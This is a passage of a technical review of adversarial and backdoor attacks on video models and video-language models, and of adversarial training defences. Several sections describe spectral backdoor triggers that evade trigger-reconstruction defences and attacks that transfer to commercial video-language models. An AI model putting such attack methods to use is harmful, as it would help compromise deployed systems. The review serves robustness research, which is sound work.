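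Li and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training videos in UCF-101, in the smaller action dataset HMDB-51, and in a 50-sign subset of a Greek Sign Language dataset. The table gives the share of triggered videos that each model assigned to the target class. The brackets give accuracy on clean videos, first without and then with poisoned training.

| Model | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Greek Sign Language |
|---|---|---|---|
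| SlowFast | 97.9% (84.5 → 81.0) | 97.6% (60.6 → 59.8) | 99.9% (95.3 → 89.6) |
| R(2+1)D | 99.4% (77.4 → 69.9) | 99.6% (53.6 → 53.0) | 100.0% (95.6 → 91.1) |
| S3D | 96.9% (90.6 → 90.3) | 90.4% (69.3 → 67.5) | 100.0% (95.4 → 93.8) |
| I3D | 97.3% (89.0 → 87.5) | 85.0% (66.6 → 59.0) | 99.5% (94.2 → 92.2) |

The backdoor also worked in TimeSformer, a transformer, with a success rate of 97.8% on UCF-101. Clean accuracy usually fell by only a few points, but in two cases it fell by more than seven.

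Triggers can work without using Fourier waves or spanning the whole clip. A trigger based on random patterns succeeded on 90.5% of videos with SlowFast on UCF-101. Wavelet triggers did at least as well as Fourier ones in most tests, although each wavelet covers just two frames and the whole trigger covers only ten of the 32. The models seem able to learn almost any fixed pattern, so the results are weak evidence about which frequencies an ordinary model depends on.

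The temporal frequency of the main trigger is uncertain. Li and colleagues give its frequencies along the time axis as 35 to 44, but a 32-frame clip has only frequencies 0 to 31. The numbers may refer to another axis or to a longer transform.

### Collateral damage and the defences tried

Li and colleagues found that a model poisoned with a trigger at one set of frequencies also responded to the trigger at others, an effect they call "collateral damage". They kept the poisoned models fixed and moved the trigger to different frequencies at test time. Lower-frequency triggers activated the backdoor in all four 3D networks. Attack success fell as the trigger's frequency rose, quickly for SlowFast but only slightly for R(2+1)D.

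They attribute this to clipping pixel values to the valid range. Clipping slightly alters every coefficient, so the poisoned training videos contained weak traces of the trigger at other frequencies. But they moved the trigger along only one of the three axes, so a model may instead have learned its unchanged coordinates on the other two. In either case, poisoning ten adjacent frequencies did not make a model depend only on those ten.

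Li and colleagues then applied several defences designed for image models to the poisoned SlowFast network. For each class, three of these defences reconstruct the smallest change that makes the network assign inputs to that class, and flag the class if the change is suspiciously small. None of the three detected the spectral trigger, but at least two detected each of the five triggers that Li and colleagues had added frame by frame for comparison.

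Attempts to repair the model did little to stop the attack. Pruning suspicious neurons reduced the attack's success rate from 97.9% to 86.8%, and retraining the model to imitate a cleaned copy reduced it to 86.1%. Retraining on reconstructed triggers had no effect. Li and colleagues also tested a method that changes the training procedure, which they simplified to save computation. It left the success rate at 97.3% and cut clean accuracy to 41.9%. A faint cartoon figure blended identically into every frame survived all four repairs about as well, so variation over time does not explain why the repairs failed.

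Li and colleagues consider it impractical to search for the trigger because the defender does not know its frequencies and the possible range is infinite. But for clips of a fixed size, the DFT has a finite number of coefficients, N. The trigger adds the same amount to the same coefficients in every poisoned video, so averaging the spectra of many videos in the target class should cancel much of their unrelated content and leave the trigger. Li and colleagues did not try this defence.

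Counting the videos under each label might be enough to detect the poisoning. If the classes were originally similar in size, relabelling a fifth of the videos from 100 other classes would make the target class about 20 times its normal size. Poisoning 5% of the data still gave success rates above 90% on SlowFast and R(2+1)D, but would make the target class about six times its normal size.

### Frequencies that distinguish ordinary actions

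Removing the bands that an attacker might use is only practical if the model does not need them. Ponbagavathi, Seibold and Roitberg (2026), in *Frame2Freq*, measured which temporal frequencies separate ordinary actions. They studied image models extended to video with adapters, small trained modules inserted into a network whose other weights stay fixed. For each clip, they took the Fourier transform of the model's features along time and averaged the power at each frequency. They then compared how much this power varied between and within action classes:

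$$D(f) = \frac{\text{variance between classes at } f}{\text{variance within classes at } f}.$$

A high D(f) means that clips of the same action have similar power at frequency f, while clips of different actions do not. With a common type of adapter, D(f) was highest at very low or very high frequencies. The Frame2Freq adapter, which processes features in the frequency domain, shifted the peak towards the middle frequencies.

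With that adapter, the most informative frequencies depended on the dataset. They were in the upper middle of the range for Something-Something V2, which shows people quickly moving objects by hand, and in the middle for datasets of furniture assembly and activities inside a car. For Diving48, a set of competitive dives, they were in the lower middle. In the image results, too, the frequencies a classifier was sensitive to changed with its training data. A filter that was harmless on one dataset could therefore remove useful motion from another.

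Ponbagavathi and colleagues define the middle range as the first five non-zero frequencies of a 16-frame clip, or about 1 to 10 cycles per second at 30 frames per second. This conversion holds only for consecutive frames. For Something-Something V2, they spread the 16 frames evenly over the whole video, so the fifth frequency in a four-second video is only 1.25 cycles per second. The middle range may therefore cover quite different speeds of motion in different datasets.

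D(f) also does not capture the direction of time, because a sequence has the same power spectrum forwards and backwards. If closing a bottle were exactly the reverse of opening it, D(f) would show no difference between them at any frequency. Yet the new adapters helped most with such near-mirror pairs in the car dataset, where accuracy rose from 66.4% to 76.9% with one image model. The adapters keep phase as well as power, so they use some information that D(f) does not measure.

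## Video foundation models and video-language models

Developers build many video systems by downloading a video foundation model, a large network pretrained on general footage, and adding a smaller part for a particular task, as in the adapted models that Ponbagavathi and colleagues studied. An attacker can download the same foundation model. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how far such an attacker can disrupt the finished systems without knowing their task.

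### Attacking the shared encoder

Call the pretrained encoder f and the task-specific part g. For a video x, the encoder produces features z = f(x), and the system's output is g(z). By the chain rule, the gradient that a white-box attacker would follow is

$$\nabla_x L\big(g(f(x))\big) = J_f(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(g(z)\big),$$

where J_f holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The attacker can compute J_f from the downloaded encoder but does not know g or the task's loss L. Lu and colleagues therefore replaced the task's loss with the distance between the features of the clean and altered videos, and increased that distance with I-FGSM. If the developers left the encoder fixed, g receives exactly the features that the attacker computed. If they fine-tuned it, the attack becomes a transfer attack between two closely related networks.

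The full attack also maximises two other terms. The temporal term makes neighbouring frames' features dissimilar, as in the universal perturbations of Kim and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues cite. The contrastive term compares each frame's altered features with the clean features of every frame in the batch. Because the attack increases this loss, it pushes altered frames to resemble other frames more than their own originals, although Lu and colleagues describe the term as aligning each altered frame with its original.

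The main test was temporal action detection, in which a system names the actions in a long video and marks when each begins and ends. Three of the four detectors use features from a fixed encoder, VideoMAE, while the fourth, AdaTAD, fine-tunes it. The attacker used the original VideoMAE with ε = 8/255 and only four steps. The table gives mean average precision (100% is perfect) on the THUMOS14 dataset.

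| Attack | ActionFormer | TriDet | DyFADet | AdaTAD (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| Feature distance only | 7.6% | 6.9% | 8.3% | 21.1% |
| Feature distance and temporal term | 6.0% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 20.2% |
| Feature distance and contrastive term | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| All three | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 10.7% |

Moving the features in any direction caused most of the damage. Fine-tuning the encoder gave some protection, but adding momentum, which combines gradients from successive steps, to the full attack lowered AdaTAD's precision to 4.1%.

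The temporal term helped somewhat but was not the main reason the attack worked, which was also true of the temporal term in the attacks on action classifiers. Averaged over the four detectors, it lowered precision from 11.0% to 9.9% by itself, and from 4.0% to 3.3% when added to the contrastive term. When the attack also used momentum, adding the temporal term to the contrastive term lowered precision by only 0.2 percentage points. That difference could be due to chance, because the average precision had a standard deviation of 0.3 points when Lu and colleagues repeated the full momentum attack with three random seeds.

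The attack also depended little on exact timing. Under the momentum attack, jittering, dropping, smoothing and resampling the frames raised average precision from 1.2% to 13.1%, still far below the roughly 50% reached on clean video. When the attacker averaged over these changes, precision fell to 10.1%.

### Results on question-answering tasks

A video-language model passes visual features to a language model, which gives text answers to questions about the video. Lu and colleagues attacked several of these models through their visual encoders, using 20 steps at 8/255. The table shows how often the full attack, with momentum, changed a correct answer to a wrong one on selected tasks from MVBench, a set of video questions. LanguageBind is a video encoder, while SigLIP is an image encoder that processes frames separately.

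| Task | LanguageBind, attacking Video-LLaVA | SigLIP, attacking LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained action | 79.0% | 74.5% |
| Object interaction | 68.0% | 71.9% |
| Action prediction | 61.2% | 73.2% |
| Scene transition | 52.9% | 38.9% |
| Action localisation | 27.4% | 70.8% |
| Moving direction | 18.0% | 77.2% |
| Object existence | 13.2% | 36.6% |
| Egocentric navigation | 7.7% | 29.6% |
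| Average, all tasks | 42.1% | 52.8% |
| Average, momentum attack without the two extra terms | 25.8% | 51.5% |

Questions about the direction of motion depend on frame order more than most. They were among the hardest to attack on Video-LLaVA and the easiest on LLaVA-NeXT, so these results do not show that tasks involving time are more vulnerable in general. A low attack success rate is also hard to interpret, because if a model makes little use of the video, altering the video will rarely change its answer.

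The two extra terms added 16 points with the video encoder but only about one with the image encoder. This might be because an encoder that combines frames gives the attacker temporal relations to disrupt. But the two systems differ in many other ways. Lu and colleagues also tested the terms separately only on action detection, where the contrastive term accounted for most of the effect.

Perturbations computed on SigLIP also transferred to two older commercial models. At 16/255, they changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers on action recognition and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's.

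### Reordering frames without adding noise

Adding a perturbation changes both the appearance of each frame and the relationship between frames. *VIDEOSTF* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) changed only which frames a model received and their order. Every frame in the altered clip comes unaltered from the same video, so an error cannot come from fine noise added to a frame. An L-infinity budget does not apply, because swapping two frames can change pixel values by almost any amount.

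The benchmark uses five transformations on the frames already sampled for the model:

- *Add* copies one or two random frames to random positions.
- *Delete* removes one or two frames.
- *Replace* substitutes other frames from the same video for one or two frames.
- *Reverse* plays the frames backwards.
- *Shuffle* puts them in random order.

Cao and colleagues measured whether a model's description of the video became repetitive, for example by repeating "the person on the right" again and again. The repetition rate is the share of descriptions in which any sequence of five tokens (words or parts of words) occurs more than once. This is a low threshold. A stricter measure is the share of descriptions that looped until they reached the length limit, which at 32 frames was between 0% and 23% on the five models for which they report it. The models always chose the most probable next token,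 so random sampling did not affect the results.

Repetition was common even on unaltered videos. The table gives the rates for ten models on 10,000 videos of up to three minutes.

| Model | 8 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 3% | 7% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, trained on video only | 63% | 58% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 15% | Input too long |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO | 11% | Input too long |
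| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 18% | 29% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 13% | 15% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 91% | 82% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8% | 11% |
| Molmo2-8B | 65% | 72% |

The transformations raised these rates in almost all cases. Averaged over eight variants, the rate rose from 7% to about 21% for LLaVA-Video-7B at 32 frames, and from 11% to about 21% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Cao and colleagues also used the transformations as an attack, making up to 30 attempts on each video that had produced a normal description. Depending on the transformation, success rates ranged from 40% to 83% on VideoLLaMA2 and from 28% to 72% on InternVL3.5-8B. The highest rate overall was 98%. Repeated attempts account for part of this success. If each random change had an independent 5% chance of causing repetition, at least one of 30 attempts would succeed on 79% of videos. Reversal, which allows only one attempt,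 was the weakest attack.

Several controls help separate timing from other causes. In an 800-video subset, LLaVA-Video-7B repeated itself on 8% of unaltered videos at 32 frames. Replacing two frames with frames from a different video raised this to 17%, while blurring, adding noise to, compressing or masking the same two frames gave 8% to 10%. Foreign frames introduce new people and objects as well as a break in time, so this comparison does not isolate timing. Adding two frames from the same video gave 18%, compared with 10% for 34 evenly sampled frames, which is better evidence that order matters. Deleting two frames gave 10%, less than the 14% for 30 evenly sampled frames, so the apparent effect of deletion came from the change in frame count.

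Cao and colleagues conclude that repetition increases when a transformation disrupts the similarity of neighbouring frames' features. They report a correlation of 0.81 across the eight variants between the change in repetition and the change in similarity. But a positive correlation means that repetition rose more where similarity fell less. The correlation also depends on one variant, shuffling, which reduced similarity by far the most while repetition fell by one percentage point. Without shuffling, the correlation across the other seven is about −0.2. Reversal left similarity unchanged and still raised repetition by three points. The experiment shows that models are sensitive to small changes in the sequence of frames, but gives little evidence that feature dissimilarity causes the failure.

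Repetition is also a different failure from misrecognition. LLaVA-Video-7B answered 83.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly on videos it had described repetitively and 86.6% on the others. The version trained only on video scored 84.9% and 84.7%, respectively. These models seem to keep most of their understanding of a video when their description of it repeats, much as action classifiers often recognise an action after its frames are shuffled.

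### Sparse sampling and pooling

Video-language models usually receive far fewer frames per second than action classifiers, which changes the temporal patterns that can reach them. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) uses 20-second driving scenes of about 40 frames each, or two frames per second. At that rate, the fastest pattern a clip can represent is one cycle per second. If a model takes only 8 of the 40 frames, the limit falls to one cycle every five seconds.

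Faster patterns alias to lower frequencies, as described earlier. Suppose an attacker adds a pattern that reverses its sign at every frame of 30-frame-per-second footage. If the model samples two frames per second, or every 15th frame, the pattern still alternates, but at one cycle per second. If it samples one frame per second, or every 30th frame, the pattern is constant. In both cases, the pattern keeps its full strength in every frame the model receives.

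*VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes frame subsampling and pooling as structural low-pass filters that dilute diffuse pixel noise. This is accurate for pooling, which averages features over several frames, but subsampling alone discards the perturbation in the skipped frames without weakening it in the others.

How much pooling weakens a perturbation depends on how the feature changes it causes are related over time. Pooling cancels changes that alternate in sign, as averaging pixels does, and over eight frames it reduces unrelated changes of equal size to about 1/√8, or 35%. However, the encoder processes the pixels before pooling, and it is not linear. For a frame encoder F, a still scene x and a pattern that alternates between +d and −d, the change in the pooled features is approximately

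$$\frac{F(x+d)+F(x-d)}{2}-F(x) \approx \frac{1}{2}\,D^2F(x)[d,d],$$

where D²F is the second derivative. The first-order effects cancel, but the second-order effect is the same for both signs and survives. An attacker who knows the encoder can also look for patterns that differ in pixels but push the features in the same direction, and averaging would leave such changes intact.

Pooling may therefore weaken attacks that make neighbouring frames' features dissimilar, because changes in different directions partly cancel. One could test this directly by adding patterns of equal size at several temporal frequencies and varying the number of frames the model samples and pools.

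### Driving scenes and free-text answers

The attack by Bin Jahlan and colleagues has two stages. The first perturbs vehicles, pedestrians and other detected objects by up to 32/255, so that the frames match their captions less well. The second perturbs, by up to 16/255, the regions where those objects move. It lowers both the similarity between neighbouring frames' features in LanguageBind and the match between the video and its captions.

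The table gives success rates on 800 videos from the dataset BDD100K and 85 scenes from nuScenes. Dolphins is a model specialised for driving.

| Model | BDD100K, first stage | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, first stage | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

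Bin Jahlan and colleagues credit the large gains on the two general-purpose models to disrupting temporal coherence. But the second stage also adds 20 optimisation steps, a different source model and a second caption loss. Video-LLaVA uses LanguageBind as its encoder, so for that model the second stage is close to an attack on the shared encoder. The perturbation also became more visible, with structural similarity to the original frames (where 1 means identical) falling from 0.93 to 0.82 on BDD100K. Running the second stage without its temporal loss would show how much of the gain comes from disrupting coherence.

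The measure of success is also lenient. Free-text answers have no fixed label, so the researchers compared each model's answers before and after the attack and counted a success when the word overlap fell below 0.5. Word overlap is usually the number of distinct words the two answers share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

By this measure, "The car slows down at the red light" and "The vehicle brakes for a red signal" overlap by only 0.17, so a harmless paraphrase would count as a successful attack. Changing "before" to "after" in "A pedestrian crossed before the car stopped" reverses the order of events but leaves an overlap of 0.75, so it would count as a failed attack. A control with unoptimised noise would show how often the wording changes without an optimised attack. Wani and colleagues found that such noise changed about half the answers of a related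 Qwen model, though the questions were multiple-choice and about still images.

*CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures an attack's effect by the drop in the attacked model's score on a benchmark where GPT-4o-mini judges whether each answer agrees in meaning with the correct one. This avoids counting every paraphrase as an error and can detect a reversal of events that word overlap misses, but it depends on how reliably GPT-4o-mini judges the answers.

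Their attack also takes the opposite approach to time. A trained network generates a perturbation of up to 16/255 for each frame, and the final stage of its training uses groups of frames from the same video to encourage coherent perturbations. The attack covers every frame because models sample frames in different ways, and might not sample the ones changed by an attack on only a few. Across seven video-language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, it improved on the best earlier attacks by an average of 22.8%.

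An attack can therefore transfer well without making neighbouring frames dissimilar, as the background-mixup attack on action classifiers also suggested. Temporal coherence is probably not the main reason for its success, because the network processes each frame separately and the average improvement was larger on still images (34.4%), where such coherence cannot help.

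## Adversarial training that scrambles fine detail across frames

Adversarial training is slow because each training step includes generating an attack on the training videos. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, Wang and colleagues try to speed it up with VFAT-WS, a method that trains on videos whose fine detail comes from the wrong frame. They chose this alteration because they believe adversarial noise lies mostly in high-frequency detail, so their experiments also test that belief.

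### Earlier methods and single-step training

Adversarial training puts one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights θ to lower the loss on the attacked input. If the attacker uses K steps of PGD, each weight update needs K gradient computations for the attack and one more for the update.

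Earlier methods for video kept the multi-step attack and changed other parts of the defense. *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos* (Lo, Valanarasu and Patel, 2020) proposed OUDefend, a small block inside a 3D ResNet-18 that learns to repair features distorted by an attack. One branch enlarges the feature maps to preserve local detail, another shrinks them to gather wider context, and the block merges their outputs. On UCF-101 at ε = 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 34.2% with the block and 33.9% with ordinary PGD training. The block helped more against an attack that alters only a border around the frame, raising accuracy from 74.8% to 81.8%. Lo and colleagues trained each model on the same attack they tested it with.

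Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, varied the attack budget during training. Their adaptive adversarial training (AAT) favours budgets at which the model currently has a high loss, and a second version raises the budget gradually from 0 to 12/255. At a test budget of 15/255 on UCF-101, accuracy was 10.6% with ordinary PGD training, 16.0% with AAT and 17.2% with the gradual version. They also trained an AAT model on several types of attack, but not on flicker. Compared with no adversarial training, this raised accuracy from zero to 80.2% under the border attack, but only from 42.3% to 53.1% under the flickering attack. Training on perturbations with spatial detail therefore gave limited protection against flicker, which has no spatial detail.

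Using a single attack step saves time, since training with PGD often takes about ten times as long, according to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). But single-step training can fail abruptly, which *Fast is better than free* (2020) named catastrophic overfitting. With ε = 8/255, step sizes above 11/255 led to 0% accuracy under PGD. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* attributes the collapse to gradient masking, in which the model learns to make its gradient a poor guide for the single-step attack, although damaging perturbations still exist and a stronger attack can find them.

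Starting the step from a random point in the budget helps prevent this. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that the random start works by making perturbations smaller. At ε = 8/255, the recommended random start and step size produced a typical perturbation of about 7/255, and a plain single step of 7/255 gave the same robustness. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this sudden collapse from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack declines gradually. Researchers are still investigating the cause of the collapse in work such as *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026).

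### Shifting the detail

VFAT-WS combines a single attack step with altered training videos. It first blurs each frame x_t with a Gaussian filter G_k, where k is the width of the filter in pixels. The blurred frame contains the broad shapes and shading, and subtracting it from the original leaves the fine detail. The method then moves the detail by N frames and adds it back:

$$P_{N,k}(x)_t = G_k x_t + \big(x_{t-N} - G_k x_{t-N}\big).$$

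A motionless part of the scene looks the same afterwards, because its detail is the same in both frames. Where something moves, its edges and texture appear N frames late. With a shift of six frames, which worked best in the researchers' tests, a frame showing a runner would also contain faint outlines of where the runner was six frames earlier. Wang and colleagues expect this to make the model associate fine detail less with the label and rely more on broad shapes.

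Deleting fine detail would be simpler than scrambling it, but would also remove useful information. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) reports that low-pass filtering can lower accuracy on clean images by 4% to 5%. VFAT-WS alters videos only during training, so the trained model receives complete frames.

The alteration that Wang and colleagues call "temporal frequency augmentation" separates spatial frequencies, not temporal ones, because the blur works within each frame. Only the shift acts on time. If the shift wraps around at the end of the clip, it changes only the phase of each temporal frequency in the detail. The detail then flickers as fast and as strongly as before, but no longer at the same time as the shapes it belongs to.

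There is one side effect on temporal frequencies, at spatial frequencies that the blur splits between the two parts. Suppose the blur keeps a share h of a spatial wave. Recombining the parts multiplies the wave's power at f cycles per T-frame clip by

$$\Big|h+(1-h)e^{-2\pi i fN/T}\Big|^2 = 1-4h(1-h)\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi fN}{T}\right).$$

The factor is 1 for the broadest shading (h = 1) and for the finest detail (h = 0). When h = 1/2 and N = 6, a pattern that repeats every 12 frames cancels itself out because its sign reverses after six frames. A pattern that repeats every six frames keeps its full strength. The shift removes some temporal frequencies at certain spatial scales, but it does not separate slow changes from fast ones.

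### Penalising disagreement between versions

The method makes two altered versions of each video. The weak version, x_W, uses a smaller shift and a narrower blur. The strong version, x_S, uses larger settings and also mixes in material from other videos. The attack then starts from random noise δ₀ and takes one PGD step on the weak version:

$$\delta_W = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla L\big(F(x_W+\delta_0),\,y\big)\Big).$$

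F(x) is the model's prediction. A separate step on the strong version gives δ_S. The total loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\Big(D\big[F(x_W+\delta_W),F(x_W)\big]+\mu\,D\big[F(x_S+\delta_S),F(x_W)\big]\Big).$$

L_CE is the usual classification loss on the weak version with and without its perturbation. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of class probabilities, p and q, with their average, m:

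$$D[p,q]=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}.$$

D is zero when the predictions are identical and never exceeds ln 2. The two D terms therefore reward consistent predictions. A model that gave every video the same prediction would reduce both terms to zero, so training also needs the classification loss. Wang and colleagues set both λ and μ to 0.8, which gives the three terms weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.64. The strong version enters the loss only through its agreement with the weak one, so the model doesn't have to fit the original label directly to a clip that contains pieces of other videos.

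### Accuracy and training time

The main experiments trained models for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) at ε = 8/255, then tested them at larger budgets against PGD and, separately, AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that includes self-tuning versions of PGD and one attack that needs no gradients. The table gives results for a 3D ResNet-18 on UCF-101, with both attacks at 16/255.

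| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | Not given |
| Multi-step PGD | 42.5% | 24.5% | 38.2% | 102 min |
| OUDefend | 42.4% | 26.2% | 36.7% | 229 min |
| AAT | 41.1% | 26.2% | 36.3% | 130 min |
| VFAT-S | 45.3% | 28.6% | 38.5% | 24 min |
| VFAT-WS | 44.5% | 31.3% | 41.0% | 40 min |

VFAT-S combines the strong alteration with a single attack step and omits the comparison between weak and strong versions. Both new methods are more accurate than the earlier defences on clean videos and under AutoAttack. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 910 videos. At that size, each AutoAttack figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so VFAT-WS's 6.8-point lead over PGD training is unlikely to be sampling error.

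However, all these models are weak classifiers by the field's standards. The standard model's 51.1% accuracy is far below the 92.3% that Kinfu and Vidal obtained on UCF-101 with a larger network pretrained on Kinetics-700. The results do not show whether shifting detail would help a model that starts from good pretrained features.

An ablation, again with AutoAttack at 16/255, shows how much each part contributes. The figures are approximate.

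| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Clean videos | 1% |
| Shifted detail, no attack | 4.7% |
| Single-step PGD, no shifted detail | 20% |
| Both | 27% |
| Full VFAT-WS | 32% |

The attack step accounts for most of the robustness. Shifting the detail adds less than four points without the attack step and about seven with it. Single-step training alone came fairly close to the 24.5% of multi-step PGD training, so it had not collapsed. The gain from shifting the detail in this experiment therefore does not come from preventing catastrophic overfitting.

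It is also unclear whether the shift in time matters. Random shifts worked less well than the regular one, which Wang and colleagues attribute to excessive movement of the detail. In the strong version, mixing videos along time alone gave about 29%, compared with 31% to 32% when the mixing also covered space. The researchers did not test an equally strong alteration that keeps the detail in its original frame, such as moving it sideways, or one that shifts entire frames without separating the detail. Either control would show whether the gain depends on the particular alteration or comes from more varied training data.

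The claimed speed gain of "nearly 490%" is relative to OUDefend, which took 236 minutes to train a second network, Pre-activation ResNet-18, while VFAT-WS took 40. PGD training, the usual method, took 99 minutes, so VFAT-WS was about 150% faster than that. OUDefend was the slowest method on every network, and Lo and colleagues had found it barely more robust to PGD attacks than ordinary PGD training. The most relevant baseline for speed would be single-step PGD without the augmentations, but Wang and colleagues do not give its training time.

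### Testing the high-frequency premise

Results from image classifiers already count against the idea that attacks need high frequencies, and Wang and colleagues' own noise experiment gives further reason to doubt it. They added high-pass or low-pass filtered random noise to videos and measured the accuracy of models trained in different ways. Models trained on shifted detail tolerated high-frequency noise best, outperforming even PGD-trained models.

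Low-frequency noise, by contrast, reduced accuracy faster in the models trained on shifted detail than in the standard model when it occupied only a narrow band at the bottom of the spectrum. These models did better only when the noise covered a wider band. Wang and colleagues interpret the early fall as a sign that the models rely more on low-frequency content, as intended. But it also means that the training made them more sensitive to some perturbations, which an attacker could use.

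The ablation is a stronger argument against the premise that attacks depend mainly on fine detail. Training on shifted detail without an attack step produced the model most tolerant of high-frequency noise, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 4.7%, compared with about 20% for the model trained with single-step PGD. If the premise were true, the first model should have been more robust. Neither random noise nor the Fourier heat maps test the worst case, so tolerance of high-frequency noise is poor evidence of robustness.

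Wang and colleagues tested VFAT-WS against nine further attacks, which alter rectangles, borders, scattered pixels or selected frames, among other things. It averaged 36.6% accuracy on the 3D ResNet-18, compared with 32.6% for PGD training. The method's main predicted weakness remains untested, because the nine do not include the flickering attack or any attack restricted to low spatial frequencies, which would test the premise directly.

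### Higher accuracy under attack than without it

The results on HMDB-51 contain an anomaly. This table gives accuracy for the 3D ResNet-18, with both attacks at 10/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.9% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Multi-step PGD | 15.7% | 26.4% | 11.8% |
| OUDefend | 20.8% | 25.8% | 13.4% |
| AAT | 18.1% | 27.4% | 11.7% |
| VFAT-WS | 36.9% | 31.6% | 29.2% |

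The three earlier defences were more accurate under PGD than on clean videos. The same thing happened on the other two networks, one of which was the transformer Video Swin. Such figures cannot measure robustness, because an attacker always has the option of leaving a video alone:

$$\Pr\big(\text{correct for every } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\Pr\big(\text{correct at } \delta=0\big).$$

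The PGD-trained model's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 15.7%, regardless of the figure in the PGD column. The model must have misclassified at least 10.7% of the test videos before the attack and classified them correctly after it.

Label leaking is one known cause of such results. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that image models trained on single-step attacks could score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The attacker uses the correct label to compute the step, and the model learns to recognise the label from the resulting pattern. The effect disappeared with multi-step attacks, whose patterns are less predictable. The earlier defences in Wang and colleagues' comparison used multi-step attacks in training, so label leaking is at most a partial explanation.

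Another possible cause is that the PGD-trained models saw only attacked videos in training and so did poorly on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues recommended mixing clean and attacked images in every training batch. VFAT-WS does something similar, since its classification loss includes the weak version without a perturbation, and it did not show the anomaly on HMDB-51. If this is the cause, part of its large lead in clean accuracy comes from the mixture rather than the shifted detail. PGD training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked videos would show whether it is.

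The PGD attack may also have been weak. Kinfu and Vidal found that its strength on video depends heavily on the step size. At ε = 8/255, the best step was about 1.8/255, and much smaller steps produced very weak attacks. A wider range of step sizes worked well against adversarially trained models, so the problem should be less severe for them. Wang and colleagues give neither the step size nor the number of steps for their PGD test. On UCF-101, raising ε from 10/255 to 16/255 lowered the PGD-trained model's accuracy only from 39.8% to 38.2%.

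A later paper by an overlapping group makes it more likely that the VFAT-WS evaluation used a weak attack. In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also attacked an adversarially trained 3D ResNet on UCF-101. At 14/255, its accuracy was 14.7% under PGD and 14.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 38.8% and 26.5% in the VFAT-WS paper. The two papers may have trained their models differently, but the gap between PGD and AutoAttack was only 0.5 points in the later one.

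The anomaly does not appear in AutoAttack's figures, but that is no evidence that the evaluation is sound. AutoAttack's standard version attacks only inputs that the model first classifies correctly, so its score cannot exceed clean accuracy. The PGD-trained model's clean accuracy on HMDB-51 was 15.7%, so it could not score above that under AutoAttack, while VFAT-WS scored 29.2%. Whatever lowered the earlier defences' clean accuracy also limited their AutoAttack scores, so the size of VFAT-WS's lead on this dataset means little.

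*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used checklist, recommends checking that a larger budget never makes an attack less successful. AAT fails this check on HMDB-51, where its accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 11.7% at 10/255 to 12.2% at 12/255. The difference is small, but it adds to the doubts about the test. Such anomalies can come from errors in the evaluation. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) examined an image defence whose reported accuracy was higher under attack than on clean data, and traced its apparent robustness to errors in the evaluation code.

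VFAT-WS had its best result with Pre-activation ResNet-18 on UCF-101, where accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.2% at 10/255 and 37.6% at 16/255, twice the training budget. Accuracy with PGD training fell from 24.3% to 16.7% over the same range. VFAT-WS's small drop might mean that the model is very robust, but gradient masking could also produce it. AutoAttack's gradient-free component makes masking less likely but doesn't rule it out. The checklist recommends raising the budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing, and trying perturbations computed on a similar model.

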